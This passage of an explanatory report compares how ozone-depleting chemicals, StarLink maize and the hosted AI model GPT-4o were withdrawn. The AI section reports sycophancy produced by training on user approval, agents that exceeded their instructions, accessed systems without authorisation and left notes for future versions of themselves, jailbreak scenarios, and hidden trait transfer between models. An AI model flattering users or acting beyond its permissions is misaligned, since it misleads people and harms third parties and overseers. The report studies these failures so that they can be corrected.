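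Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Within weeks, research flights over Antarctica produced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. The treaty required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which was too little. In the late 1980s the world was releasing roughly five times as much CFC-12 each year as the atmosphere removed, so the concentration would have kept rising even with emissions halved. But the treaty also required expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years, and it allowed members to speed up existing cuts without ratifying a new agreement. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to the end of 1995, though developing countries had until 2010.

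### Why governments could agree

The ban was easier to carry out because a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could regulate these companies' factories without tracing hundreds of millions of refrigerators.

Substitutes were available for some uses and expected for others. Spray cans, once the largest use, could use cheap hydrocarbons as propellants. DuPont had largely stopped looking for new refrigerants around 1980 but said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market. American producers also had a commercial reason to prefer a treaty to a national law, which would have restricted them but not their foreign competitors.

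The treaty put countries that stayed out at a trade disadvantage. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members and later could not sell to them, and they restricted trade in goods containing CFCs, such as air conditioners. Poorer countries objected that they were being asked to pay for damage richer ones had done. In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching away from CFCs, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. In November 2026 members agreed on a fund budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty.

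Governments could exempt uses of CFCs that were essential for health and had no ready substitute. American pharmacies kept selling CFC versions of the most common asthma inhalers until the end of 2008, thirteen years after ordinary production of CFCs had stopped. A sudden ban would have put people with asthma at risk to prevent a very small amount of ozone loss.

### How long the gases last

If all emissions stopped, the amount of a CFC in the air would fall by a constant fraction each year:

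share left after t years = e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the gas's atmospheric lifetime, the time it takes for the amount to fall to about 37%. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which the World Meteorological Organization publishes with UN and other agencies, puts the lifetime of CFC-12 at more than 100 years. Standard values are 102 years for CFC-12 and 52 for CFC-11. After 50 years, the shares left are:

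CFC-11: e^(−50/52) ≈ 38%

CFC-12: e^(−50/102) ≈ 61%

After a century, 15% of the CFC-11 and 38% of the CFC-12 would remain. Methyl chloroform, a cleaning solvent that the treaty also bans, has a lifetime of about five years, so less than 1% is left after 25 years. Under the same ban, equally well enforced, one chemical can therefore nearly disappear from the air within a generation while most of another remains.

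Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals began to fall steeply in the late 1980s, but the amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere did not peak until around 2000. Over Antarctica, the level of ozone-depleting chemicals has since fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment, due at the end of the year, may revise these dates.

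Ozone outside the polar regions is expected to return to its 1980 level by 2040, but this date makes the ban seem to work faster than it does. Carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the destruction of ozone, so ozone can recover while there is still more chlorine than in 1980. Chlorine (strictly, a weighted total of chlorine and bromine) is not expected to fall to its 1980 level at middle latitudes until 2066. In 2006 scientists expected this to happen by 2049, but by 2022 they had moved the date 17 years later.

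*The return to 1980 stratospheric halogen levels* (Lickley, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) examines the causes of the delay. Part of it is only a change in the calculation, because scientists revised their estimates of how long the gases last and how much damage they do. The University of Maryland's summary of the study, *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*, attributes the rest to higher-than-expected emissions from old equipment, chemical plants and undocumented production.

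### Old foam and secret production

The Montreal Protocol restricts the production and trade of CFCs but does not require anyone to collect those already in use. Insulating foam in walls and refrigerators leaks CFC-11 for decades, and old cooling systems contain CFC-12. Technicians can drain a refrigerator and destroy the gas, which is the closest equivalent to a recall here, but this costs money and the owner gains nothing from it. Foam inside a building is even harder to recover.

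The leaks also make cheating difficult to detect. Scientists cannot see every source, so they work backwards from measurements of the air:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount in the air ÷ lifetime

Without emissions, the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere would fall by about 1.9% a year. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by a little under 1% a year, which was consistent with leaks from old foam. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2010. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer and climate* later confirmed that leaks from known stocks could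 not account for the increase in emissions.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam factories that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 researchers used air measurements from South Korean and Japanese islands and wind models to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen to about their pre-2013 level.

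The response was fast for an international treaty. Emissions fell substantially within about a year of the first report, but by then the secret production had gone on for several years. The response also depended on where the monitoring stations happened to be. Large parts of the world have none nearby, and in 2022 WMO could not tell whether all the unexpected emissions had ended. In November 2026 members again failed to agree on arrangements for new stations.

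Legal emissions now matter more than cheating. The treaty exempts feedstocks, chemicals that factories turn into other chemicals, because experts in the 1990s thought that only about 0.5% would leak and that production would shrink. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates typical leaks at 3.6% and reports that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At this leak rate, chlorine at middle latitudes will return to its 1980 level in about 2073. Cutting leaks to 0.5% would bring that forward to about 2066. Banning feedstocks outright would bring it forward only about one more year, to 2065, and would cut off the supply of materials such as a plastic used in electric car batteries. These projections depend on guesses about demand as far ahead as 2050, and the delay could be anywhere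 from six to 11 years.

### How much the ban achieved

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a worldwide ban that worked. Every country has ratified it, and the Ozone Secretariat says that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, excluding feedstocks, have been phased out. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, calculated that the 2026 ozone hole would have been about 2.5 to 5 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of 2000. In a 2009 simulation by Newman and his colleagues, a world in which production kept growing by 3% a year lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and WMO estimates that controlling them will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with a similar scenario of unchecked growth.

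Those figures measure the harm that the ban prevented, but the ban could do little about the harm already under way. Average ozone worldwide is still about 2% lower than before CFCs began to deplete it, according to *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*. Skin cancer can appear decades after the exposure that caused it, so some people will fall ill because of the thin ozone of the 1990s after the layer has recovered.

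The world was also lucky that industry built its refrigerants around chlorine rather than bromine. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively. He argued that bromine-based refrigerants could have caused an ozone hole over the whole world, in every season, by the 1970s. Scientists would have had almost no time to understand it, and the gases would have lingered after any ban.

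### The substitutes' own faults

Industry first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which were always meant to be temporary. They do less damage to ozone because most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) came next. They contain no chlorine, so they hardly affect ozone, but many are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners, warms the climate about 1,500 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, though still several times less than a tonne of CFC-12. The switch from CFCs therefore helped the climate too, although the benefit was shrinking as demand for cooling grew.

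In 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs. The Kigali Amendment uses the institutions that had worked for CFCs, including the fund and the expert panels, and should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. That estimate leaves out HFC-23, a by-product of making one of the HCFCs, whose emissions WMO found to be as much as eight times larger than expected. By July 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, 25 of the Protocol's members had not ratified the amendment.

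The newest refrigerants, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), break down within days or weeks and so cause little warming. But factories make some of them from carbon tetrachloride, the feedstock that contributes most to the delay in ozone recovery. Some also break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which covers UN talks, reported from the treaty members' 2025 meeting that nearly a third of the gases the treaty controls can be classed as "forever chemicals". The treaty's expert panels are studying how refrigerants turn into the acid and how it affects the environment, while production of HFOs continues to grow.

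## Products that spread: StarLink maize in the food supply

Unlike CFCs, maize reproduces. A plant produces hundreds of kernels, and its pollen can carry its genes into the next field, so a faulty variety may spread even after its maker stops selling it. StarLink was an American maize that farmers could legally sell only for animal feed and industrial use. In September 2000 it turned up in taco shells, and food companies recalled nearly 300 products, though nobody confirmed that it had made anyone ill. Farmers had planted it on less than 0.5% of the country's maize land, but removing almost all of it from the grain supply took about five years.

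### Approved for animals only

StarLink carried a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The gene made the plant produce Cry9C, a protein that kills the European corn borer and some other insects. American law treats such a protein as a pesticide, so StarLink needed a licence from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008) explains why the agency hesitated to approve StarLink for human food. Cry9C withstood heat and broke down slowly in simulated digestive fluid, as many food allergens do. An animal study also raised suspicions, although the protein's sequence did not resemble that of any known allergen. No test can settle whether a protein will cause food allergies if its source never has. In 1998 the agency therefore approved StarLink only for animal feed and industrial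 use while it waited for more evidence. Growers had to sign an agreement to keep the grain out of human food. The restriction also covered other maize within 660 feet (about 200 metres) of a StarLink field, because StarLink might have pollinated it.

Farmers planted about 9,000 acres of StarLink in 1998, 248,000 in 1999 and 350,000 in 2000, when it made up 0.43% of American maize. Its share never exceeded 1.5% in any state.

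### How a small crop got into so much grain

The approval assumed that people would keep apart two kinds of yellow maize that look the same. Taylor and Tick's *The StarLink Case* collects reports of how this failed. Some growers did not know about the restriction or forgot it, according to a manager at Aventis CropScience, which owned StarLink by 2000. Many grew StarLink on a small part of a large farm, and some harvested it with their other maize. Farmers then sold to grain elevators, which stored loads from many farms in the same bins and unknowingly passed the mixture on to mills. Aventis had some warning from a survey it commissioned in December 1999, in which two of 230 StarLink growers said they had sold the grain for food or export, and another 12.6% did not know what had happened to it after the sale.

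StarLink's gene had also reached seed stocks, probably in part through stray pollen. In November 2000 the seed company Garst announced that it had found Cry9C in an ordinary hybrid it had produced in 1998. By the following April at least 78 seed companies had found Cry9C in their seed.

Lin, Price and Allen (2002), economists at the US Department of Agriculture, estimated in *StarLink* that 2.6 million bushels of StarLink and neighbouring maize, sold near mills before October 2000, could have mixed with 124 million bushels of other maize. This is an upper bound for those areas, since it assumes that all the maize sold there was mixed, but it leaves out the 1999 crop, which had passed through the system untested. Aventis, which used reports from grain handlers and counted both crops, put the total at more than 430 million bushels, equal to about 4% of one year's American harvest.

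A little StarLink could spoil a lot of grain because the tests were so sensitive. Inspectors used paper strips that could detect one StarLink kernel among 800, and they tested three samples of 800 from each load. If a fraction q of the kernels in a load are StarLink, then

chance that the load fails = 1 − (1 − q)²⁴⁰⁰

At q = 0.2%, the chance is 99%. If the whole 2000 harvest had been mixed evenly, q would have been about 0.43% everywhere and practically every load would have failed. Only about 5% to 10% of shipments did, largely because most of the StarLink crop stayed on farms or was fed to animals. The rate was much higher for exports to Japan. Carter (2008), in *Is USDA Accounting for Costs to Farmers Caused by Contamination from Genetically*, told Congress that 70% of the samples Japan tested between September and December 2000 were positive. A ship's cargo combines grain from many farms,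 which may explain part of the difference.

### The recall

Genetically Engineered Food Alert, a coalition of campaign groups, discovered StarLink in food by paying a laboratory to test taco shells from a supermarket near Washington. The FDA could not immediately check the result, because EPA had not required StarLink's owner to supply a test to detect it in food. Kraft, which sold the taco shells, confirmed the finding with its own tests and recalled the shells on September 22, four days after the news broke. The mill that supplied the flour had bought maize only from farmers contracted to grow approved varieties, none of them genetically modified.

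Other companies then recalled products too. According to Lin and colleagues, the recalled products included more than 70 kinds of corn chips, more than 80 kinds of taco shells and nearly 100 foods sold to restaurants. Companies recalled many of these as a precaution, without having found StarLink in them.

Taking food off the shelves did not remove the grain that would go into the next batch. Aventis stopped seed sales within days and gave up its licence in October. It also agreed to pay farmers 25 cents a bushel above the local price if they fed StarLink to their own animals, sold it for feed or sold it to the government. Aventis said about 88% of that year's crop was still on farms or had gone to feed, and it expected to spend about $100 million tracing and buying back the rest.

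The rest had already gone to elevators and mills, where StarLink kernels could not be sorted from the others. But mills could test each load as it arrived and turn away any that failed, which was far easier than finding the grain on every farm or the food in every kitchen. The FDA advised this for dry mills, which grind maize into flour and meal. Wet mills, which make syrup, oil and starch, had less need to test because their process removes nearly all the protein. Aventis supplied the test strips, and more than 400 mills and other grain handlers eventually ran over four million tests.

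Mills could also turn away loads without anyone having to destroy them, because StarLink was legal as animal feed and animals eat about 60% of American maize. Lin and colleagues point out that redirecting wheat would be much harder, because animals eat little of it and feed sells for much less than flour.

Seed companies were the other good place to test, because planting clean seed would make the next year's harvest cleaner. The Department of Agriculture offered to spend $15 million to $20 million buying contaminated seed from small companies before the 2001 planting. Some StarLink still got past the checks. Many food companies had switched to white maize, which was supposed to be free of it, but in July 2001 the FDA found StarLink's genetic material in white tortilla chips.

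### What it cost

Most of the farmers who lost money had never grown StarLink. Carter and a colleague calculated that StarLink lowered the price of all American maize by 6% for at least six months, costing other growers roughly $500 million. This is plausible, since growers earned about $15.2 billion from maize in 2000, and 6% of half a year's income is about $460 million. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008) cites another group of economists who put the lost revenue at $26 million to $288 million. The estimates differ because many other things affect the price of maize, and nobody knows what it would have been without StarLink.

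The effect on trade is also disputed. Between November 2000 and March 2002, Japan bought 40% less American maize for making starch than in the corresponding earlier period, and South Korea bought 48% less for uses other than feed. According to Lin and colleagues, exports to the two countries fell mostly for reasons other than StarLink, including large South American harvests, Chinese subsidies and Japan's purchases from South Africa. But Japan bought from South Africa partly because of StarLink. Japanese buyers paid a much higher premium for South African maize in 2001 than in 2000, and Lin and colleagues say one reason was that they wanted to avoid StarLink.

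### Whether anyone became ill

After the recall made the news, people began telling the FDA that they had reacted badly to foods containing maize. The agency asked the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to investigate. *Investigation of Human Health Effects Associated with Potential Exposure to Genetically Modified* (2001) describes CDC's review of reports from 51 people. CDC staff set aside 23, for example because the symptoms came too late or because others at the same meal had been sick, which suggested an infection. They interviewed 24 of the remaining 28 and obtained blood from 17.

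The FDA then developed a test for IgE, the type of antibody behind sudden allergic reactions. Its laboratory coated small wells with Cry9C, added blood serum and measured how much IgE stuck to the protein. For comparison, it used 21 samples that CDC had stored since before 1996, when nobody had eaten StarLink, and samples from six people with many allergies. A positive result was one more than 2.5 times the average for the stored samples. The results for all 17 people were well below that level.

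The test could detect allergies to cats, grass and peanuts when the wells contained those allergens instead of Cry9C. But the laboratory had no blood from anyone known to be allergic to Cry9C, so it could not be certain the test would detect that allergy. Some people also have food allergies without detectable IgE. Even with a perfect test, 17 negative results would be consistent with Cry9C having caused up to 16% of reactions like these.

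The complaints were weak evidence against StarLink. Taylor and Tick cite government tests of 11 food samples from people who had complained, and ten of the samples contained no StarLink. This makes it less likely that Cry9C caused those reactions. It also means that the blood tests provide little evidence about whether Cry9C can cause allergies, because many of the people may never have eaten it.

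The CDC studied only people who had eaten maize products, which left out mill workers who breathed in maize dust. *Clinical and laboratory investigation of allergy to genetically modified foods*, a medical review, notes that farm workers can become sensitised to some *Bacillus thuringiensis* extracts after exposure to sprays made from the bacterium. It also says that the tools for detecting such harm after a food goes on sale are limited.

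EPA's outside advisers concluded that Cry9C had a "medium likelihood" of being an allergen, but that people were eating too little of it for allergies to be likely. In 2000 the agency estimated that 99.9% of Americans ate less than 57 micrograms of it a day. Even that amount might be unsafe, since 10 to 100 micrograms of protein in a meal can set off mild reactions in people already allergic to foods such as peanuts or milk. Aventis asked EPA to legalise small amounts of StarLink in food, which would have made most of the recall unnecessary. EPA refused because its advisers, though they thought the intake estimate was considerably too high, could not name a safe level.

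### How StarLink disappeared

In 2001, about 9.5% of tests at mills and elevators were positive for StarLink. The share fell to 0.04% in the year to August 2005 and 0.01% in the year to September 2006, an average drop of roughly three-quarters each year. The Department of Agriculture's testing service had its last positive result in April 2005.

By then many of the remaining positive results may have been false. A government laboratory retested 56 positives from 2004 and 2005 with the same kind of strip, and 42 were negative. With a more sensitive test, the laboratory also found apparent traces of Cry9C in 16 of 155 kernels of maize bred in the 1970s and early 1980s, before StarLink existed. A second laboratory could not reproduce this result. Even if StarLink was gone, tests could show only that it had become extremely rare.

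EPA (2007) proposed an end to testing that October. According to its final analysis, even the most exposed Americans were eating about 8,000 times less Cry9C than in 2000, though part of the difference came from changes in how analysts estimated exposure. Turning away the last loads that tested positive reduced exposure almost no further. Testing officially ended in April 2008, when FDA withdrew the advice to test in a notice titled *Guidance for Industry on the Food and Drug Administration Recommendations for Sampling*.

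After StarLink, EPA stopped approving genetically modified crops for animal feed alone, and it now requires developers to supply a quick test for the new gene. *StarLink Corn A Risk Analysis* (2002) had called for valid tests because enforcement and post-market surveillance are impossible without them.

### If the plants had spread on their own

Testing removed StarLink from food, but it could not have kept up for long with a plant that was spreading by itself. Let R be the number of plants next year for each plant this year if nobody sows the variety on purpose. Then

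plants after t years = plants now × Rᵗ

For StarLink, R was far below 1. Most American farmers buy new hybrid maize seed every year, and maize barely survives without people because its kernels stay attached to the cob. Its close wild relatives grow mainly in Mexico and Central America, far from most StarLink fields. Once seed companies had cleaned up their stocks, the supply chain only had to use up the old grain.

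Contaminated seed can keep a variety in circulation because farmers plant it without knowing. In 2006, a genetically modified rice called LibertyLink, which had been grown only in field trials, was found in commercial American rice. It had got into foundation seed, the stock that seed producers multiply for farmers. The next spring, farmers could not plant two varieties that had covered about 30% of the South's long-grain rice land. Carter concluded from the StarLink and LibertyLink cases that the technology is "not easily reversible". That is true of the lost sales but too pessimistic about StarLink itself, which almost vanished within five years.

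A gene that helped wild plants to survive could push R above 1. If R were 1.2, the population would recover from a clean-up that destroyed 90% of the plants in about 13 years, and from one that destroyed 99% in about 25. Wild plants also do not pass through mills, where grain can easily be tested and buyers can turn it away. Copies of an AI model's weights can multiply after release too, although people have to make them.

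Creeping bentgrass, a grass used on golf courses, comes closer to this case. The American company Scotts tested a version that survived a common weedkiller. Bentgrass is a perennial with wild relatives in the United States. According to GAO, evidence in a lawsuit showed that the modified grass had pollinated some of them near a test site. The gene helps a wild plant only where people spray that weedkiller, so it was unlikely to take over the countryside. In 2007 Scotts paid a $500,000 fine for breaking field trial rules. Three years later the grass was growing along irrigation canals in eastern Oregon, where nobody had planted it and the usual weedkiller didn't work on it.

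## AI run on the developer's servers: the rollback and retirement of GPT-4o

The developer of a hosted AI model can replace it for every user at once, because the model runs on servers that the developer controls or rents. People use it over the internet, so there are no copies to collect from them. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, has used this control twice on GPT-4o, a model it launched in May 2024. In April 2025 it undid a faulty update within about four days. In August 2025 it removed the model from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people had protested.

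### The update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of signals scores them for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal favoured flattery.

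An invented example shows how a modest change can tip the balance. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the older signals have weight 1 − w, then

honest answer = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the flattering answer once the weight w exceeds about 0.29. At 0.2, it would still favour the honest answer and nobody would see a problem. OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and more recent data. The company thinks that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

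The updated model praised users too readily, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. It can be dangerous, for example when a user is thinking of stopping a medicine.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. But the trial relied on much the same signs of approval that the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass.

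OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the fault. Some said the model felt slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone. OpenAI gave more weight to its good metrics than to a few testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored the model's use and read complaints over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was too flattering. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The completion rate was effectively 100%, slightly higher than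 even Australia's compulsory air bag recall achieved.

A hosted model can also expose people to harm as quickly as its developer can withdraw the model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A harm affecting one user in a million could have reached hundreds of people within days, whereas Medtronic's faulty lead took three years to reach 268,000 patients. Releasing the update to 1% of users for a week would have exposed about five million people and might still have revealed the problem.

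This fault was also unusually easy to see. Users could recognise absurd praise at once and post it online. A small increase in bad medical advice would have been harder to notice, and users would have had little reason to blame the update for it, since OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it.

A rollback also restores any flaws in the earlier version. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April. Later in 2025, several families sued the company in California, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. OpenAI denied responsibility in the first of these cases.

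### Users who wanted the old model back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its older models from ordinary ChatGPT accounts. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI gave no notice and that people's old GPT-4o chats now opened in GPT-5 (Willison (2025)). The removal was meant to simplify the product and was not a safety recall, but it shows how users react when a model suddenly disappears.

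Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the next day to bring the model back for paying subscribers. By August 12 they could select it again, and Altman said they would get "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman as saying that attachment to AI models seemed stronger than attachment to earlier technology, and that removing them suddenly had been a mistake.

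These users had a substitute that OpenAI considered better, and it appeared in the same window at the same price. A family without a boiler has a much clearer need. But a person can't easily replace a confidant with a stranger who is better at mathematics, and somebody who has spent months adjusting instructions to suit one model may have to start again with the next. (Institutions can be tied even more tightly to a model, as the Pentagon was to Claude, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.)

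Nobody measured how much harm the removal did. Ten thousand votes for an angry post show that many people objected, but they don't show how many were seriously harmed. The users with the strongest claim to need GPT-4o, such as people who relied on it during a depression, were also among those a flattering model could hurt most. A company removing it for safety reasons would therefore have faced its strongest opposition from some of the people it was trying to protect.

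On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time on February 13 (OpenAI (2026)). It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. By then about 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, which at ChatGPT's size is still hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI went ahead with the removal although some of them protested under the slogan #keep4o. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* noted that they had raised concerns about accessibility.

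Even when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it removed the model in stages. Business and education customers could keep using it in their customised chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Programmers could still use it through the API, the connection that lets other software send requests to a model. A determined user could therefore have kept talking to GPT-4o through another company's app.

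The "plenty of notice" had turned out to be 15 days. OpenAI gave more warning of later retirements. In May 2026, its *Model release notes* gave 90 days' notice to users of the model o3 and 30 days' notice to users of GPT-4.5. Large customers can also switch some older models back on for a limited time while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

Long notice before retirement suits a model that is merely out of date, but if a model is dangerous, 90 days' notice means 90 more days of harm. A developer that has led its customers to expect long notice may also find it harder to withdraw a model overnight, unless its contracts and public statements make an exception for safety withdrawals.

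### A plan for correcting released models

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave the first full account of what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. The three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and borrowed much of their approach from cybersecurity. They grouped the possible measures into five kinds, each of which needs its own preparation. They spell out some of that preparation, and the rest follows from the measures themselves.

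| Correction | Examples | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block people who misuse the model, or keep access only for an approved list | Verified identities, including those of people who use the model through another company's app |
| Access limits | Cap the number of prompts per hour, or the number of users | Usage records, and a threshold at which the cap applies |
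| Feature limits | Filter out dangerous answers, or stop the model acting without supervision | Tested filters, and features that staff can turn off separately |
| Use limits | Forbid high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from the web | Knowledge of what customers do with the model, and contracts that allow the change |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power to its servers, or destroy it | Fallback systems for users, and someone with clear authority to decide |

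The milder measures matter because suddenly shutting down a model could cause deaths or serious economic loss in some industries, O'Brien and colleagues warn. They imagine criminals and political groups using a model to run large numbers of automated agents. In this scenario, the developer lowers the hourly prompt limit for all customers except those it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. This slows the attackers while hospitals and ambulance services keep using the model as usual.

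Limiting access to an approved list of customers does not always help. In the second imagined case, attackers use a leaked model to find ways around the safety filters of a stronger hosted one. The stronger model then gives out instructions for making a dangerous virus. The developer decides against keeping access for trusted customers because the attackers could break into their accounts. It removes the model for everyone and moves safety-critical users first, to weaker models or human operators.

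The framework has four stages. In the first, preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action and agrees on fallbacks with its customers. It then monitors the model in use, corrects it when necessary, and finally repairs the model and restores service. Some corrections should start automatically, because software can fail before people have time to meet, but people also need to be able to act when the automatic triggers miss something. In April 2025 OpenAI could remove the update, but it had no test for sycophancy and no rule that would have let its testers' doubts stop the release.

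O'Brien and colleagues doubted that companies would always be willing to use these powers. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew a public demonstration of its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, but hardly anyone had come to rely on either. A company that withdraws a widely used model may break its customers' products and drive them to a less cautious rival, so they suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to make shutdown a realistic choice. Protests led OpenAI to reverse its removal of GPT-4o within days, which partly supports this concern, though the company had much less reason to stand by the removal than it would have had with a dangerous model.

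The framework applies only to hosted models. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can no longer enforce any of the five restrictions on them.

### What developers have added since

After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or an unreliable personality block a release, even if the evidence was only a tester's judgement. It also said it would sometimes invite volunteers to try an update before release, and would announce even small changes.

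By 2026 OpenAI was doing much more monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, describes monitoring of all deployments in which the model uses tools, and stricter refusals for users the company has flagged as high risk. Both are versions of measures that O'Brien and colleagues had proposed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that the new monitoring takes 20% extra computing power. This is a large continuing expense, and a competitor that skips the monitoring can charge less.

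Outside testers have also found faults that OpenAI then fixed before release. SecureBio, a research group that studies biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version rarely refused requests for help in getting around biological screening when its separate safety filters were off, but refused them all when the filters were on. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request even without the filters, and released the model on November 17. The weakness would have mattered most if the filters had failed, and fixing it before release spared OpenAI a later correction.

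The law now requires some of this preparation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, along with possible measures to correct them. California requires large developers to publish how they would identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Neither law requires a company to prove in a drill that it could withdraw a model within a day.

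### What remains after a model is switched off

Switching off a model stops it from producing new answers but does not undo what people have already done with the old ones. If someone quit a job or stopped taking a medicine in April 2025 because GPT-4o approved of the idea, OpenAI's rollback did not reverse that decision. OpenAI's posts might alert that person to the fault, but only if they saw the posts and realised that their own conversation was affected.

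Code written by a model lasts longer than most advice because programmers copy it into products that may run for years, even after the model is withdrawn. Suppose a faulty model has written a million pieces of code and one in a thousand contains a security hole. Withdrawing the model would leave 1,000 holes in other companies' systems, and each company would have to find its own.

The developer could help by telling customers which answers to check, but it may not have kept the records needed to do so. In 2025, OpenAI's standard practice was to delete records of API requests after about 30 days, and for some customers it kept none. Deletion protects privacy, but it may make a fault discovered after six months impossible to trace. By comparison, sellers of ordinary consumer goods in the EU must be able to trace their supplies for six years. Even complete API records would show only who received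 the code, not where they later used it.

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can also change other people's systems directly. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Turning off an agent does not restore a file it has deleted or recover data it has sent elsewhere, and the agent may have left instructions behind. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the attorneys general of fifteen states ordered the company to preserve its evidence. The Next Web reported that the order covered any notes the agents had left for future versions of themselves.

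A model can also pass on some of its behaviour through distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's answers. A rival can do this without permission. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's safety document, notes that the company strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2. Such protections can reduce future copying but cannot retrieve answers that a rival has already collected.

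Removing visibly bad answers from the training data may not stop a model's faults from passing to later models. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues prompted a model to be fond of owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They trained a second model on the numbers alone, which then named owls as its favourite animal far more often. They found that harmful tendencies transferred in the same way. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or a very similar base model, so it is a greater danger inside one company than between competitors. A developer that withdraws a model for a hidden fault should therefore check every later model it trained on that model's answers.

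### Who can order a recall

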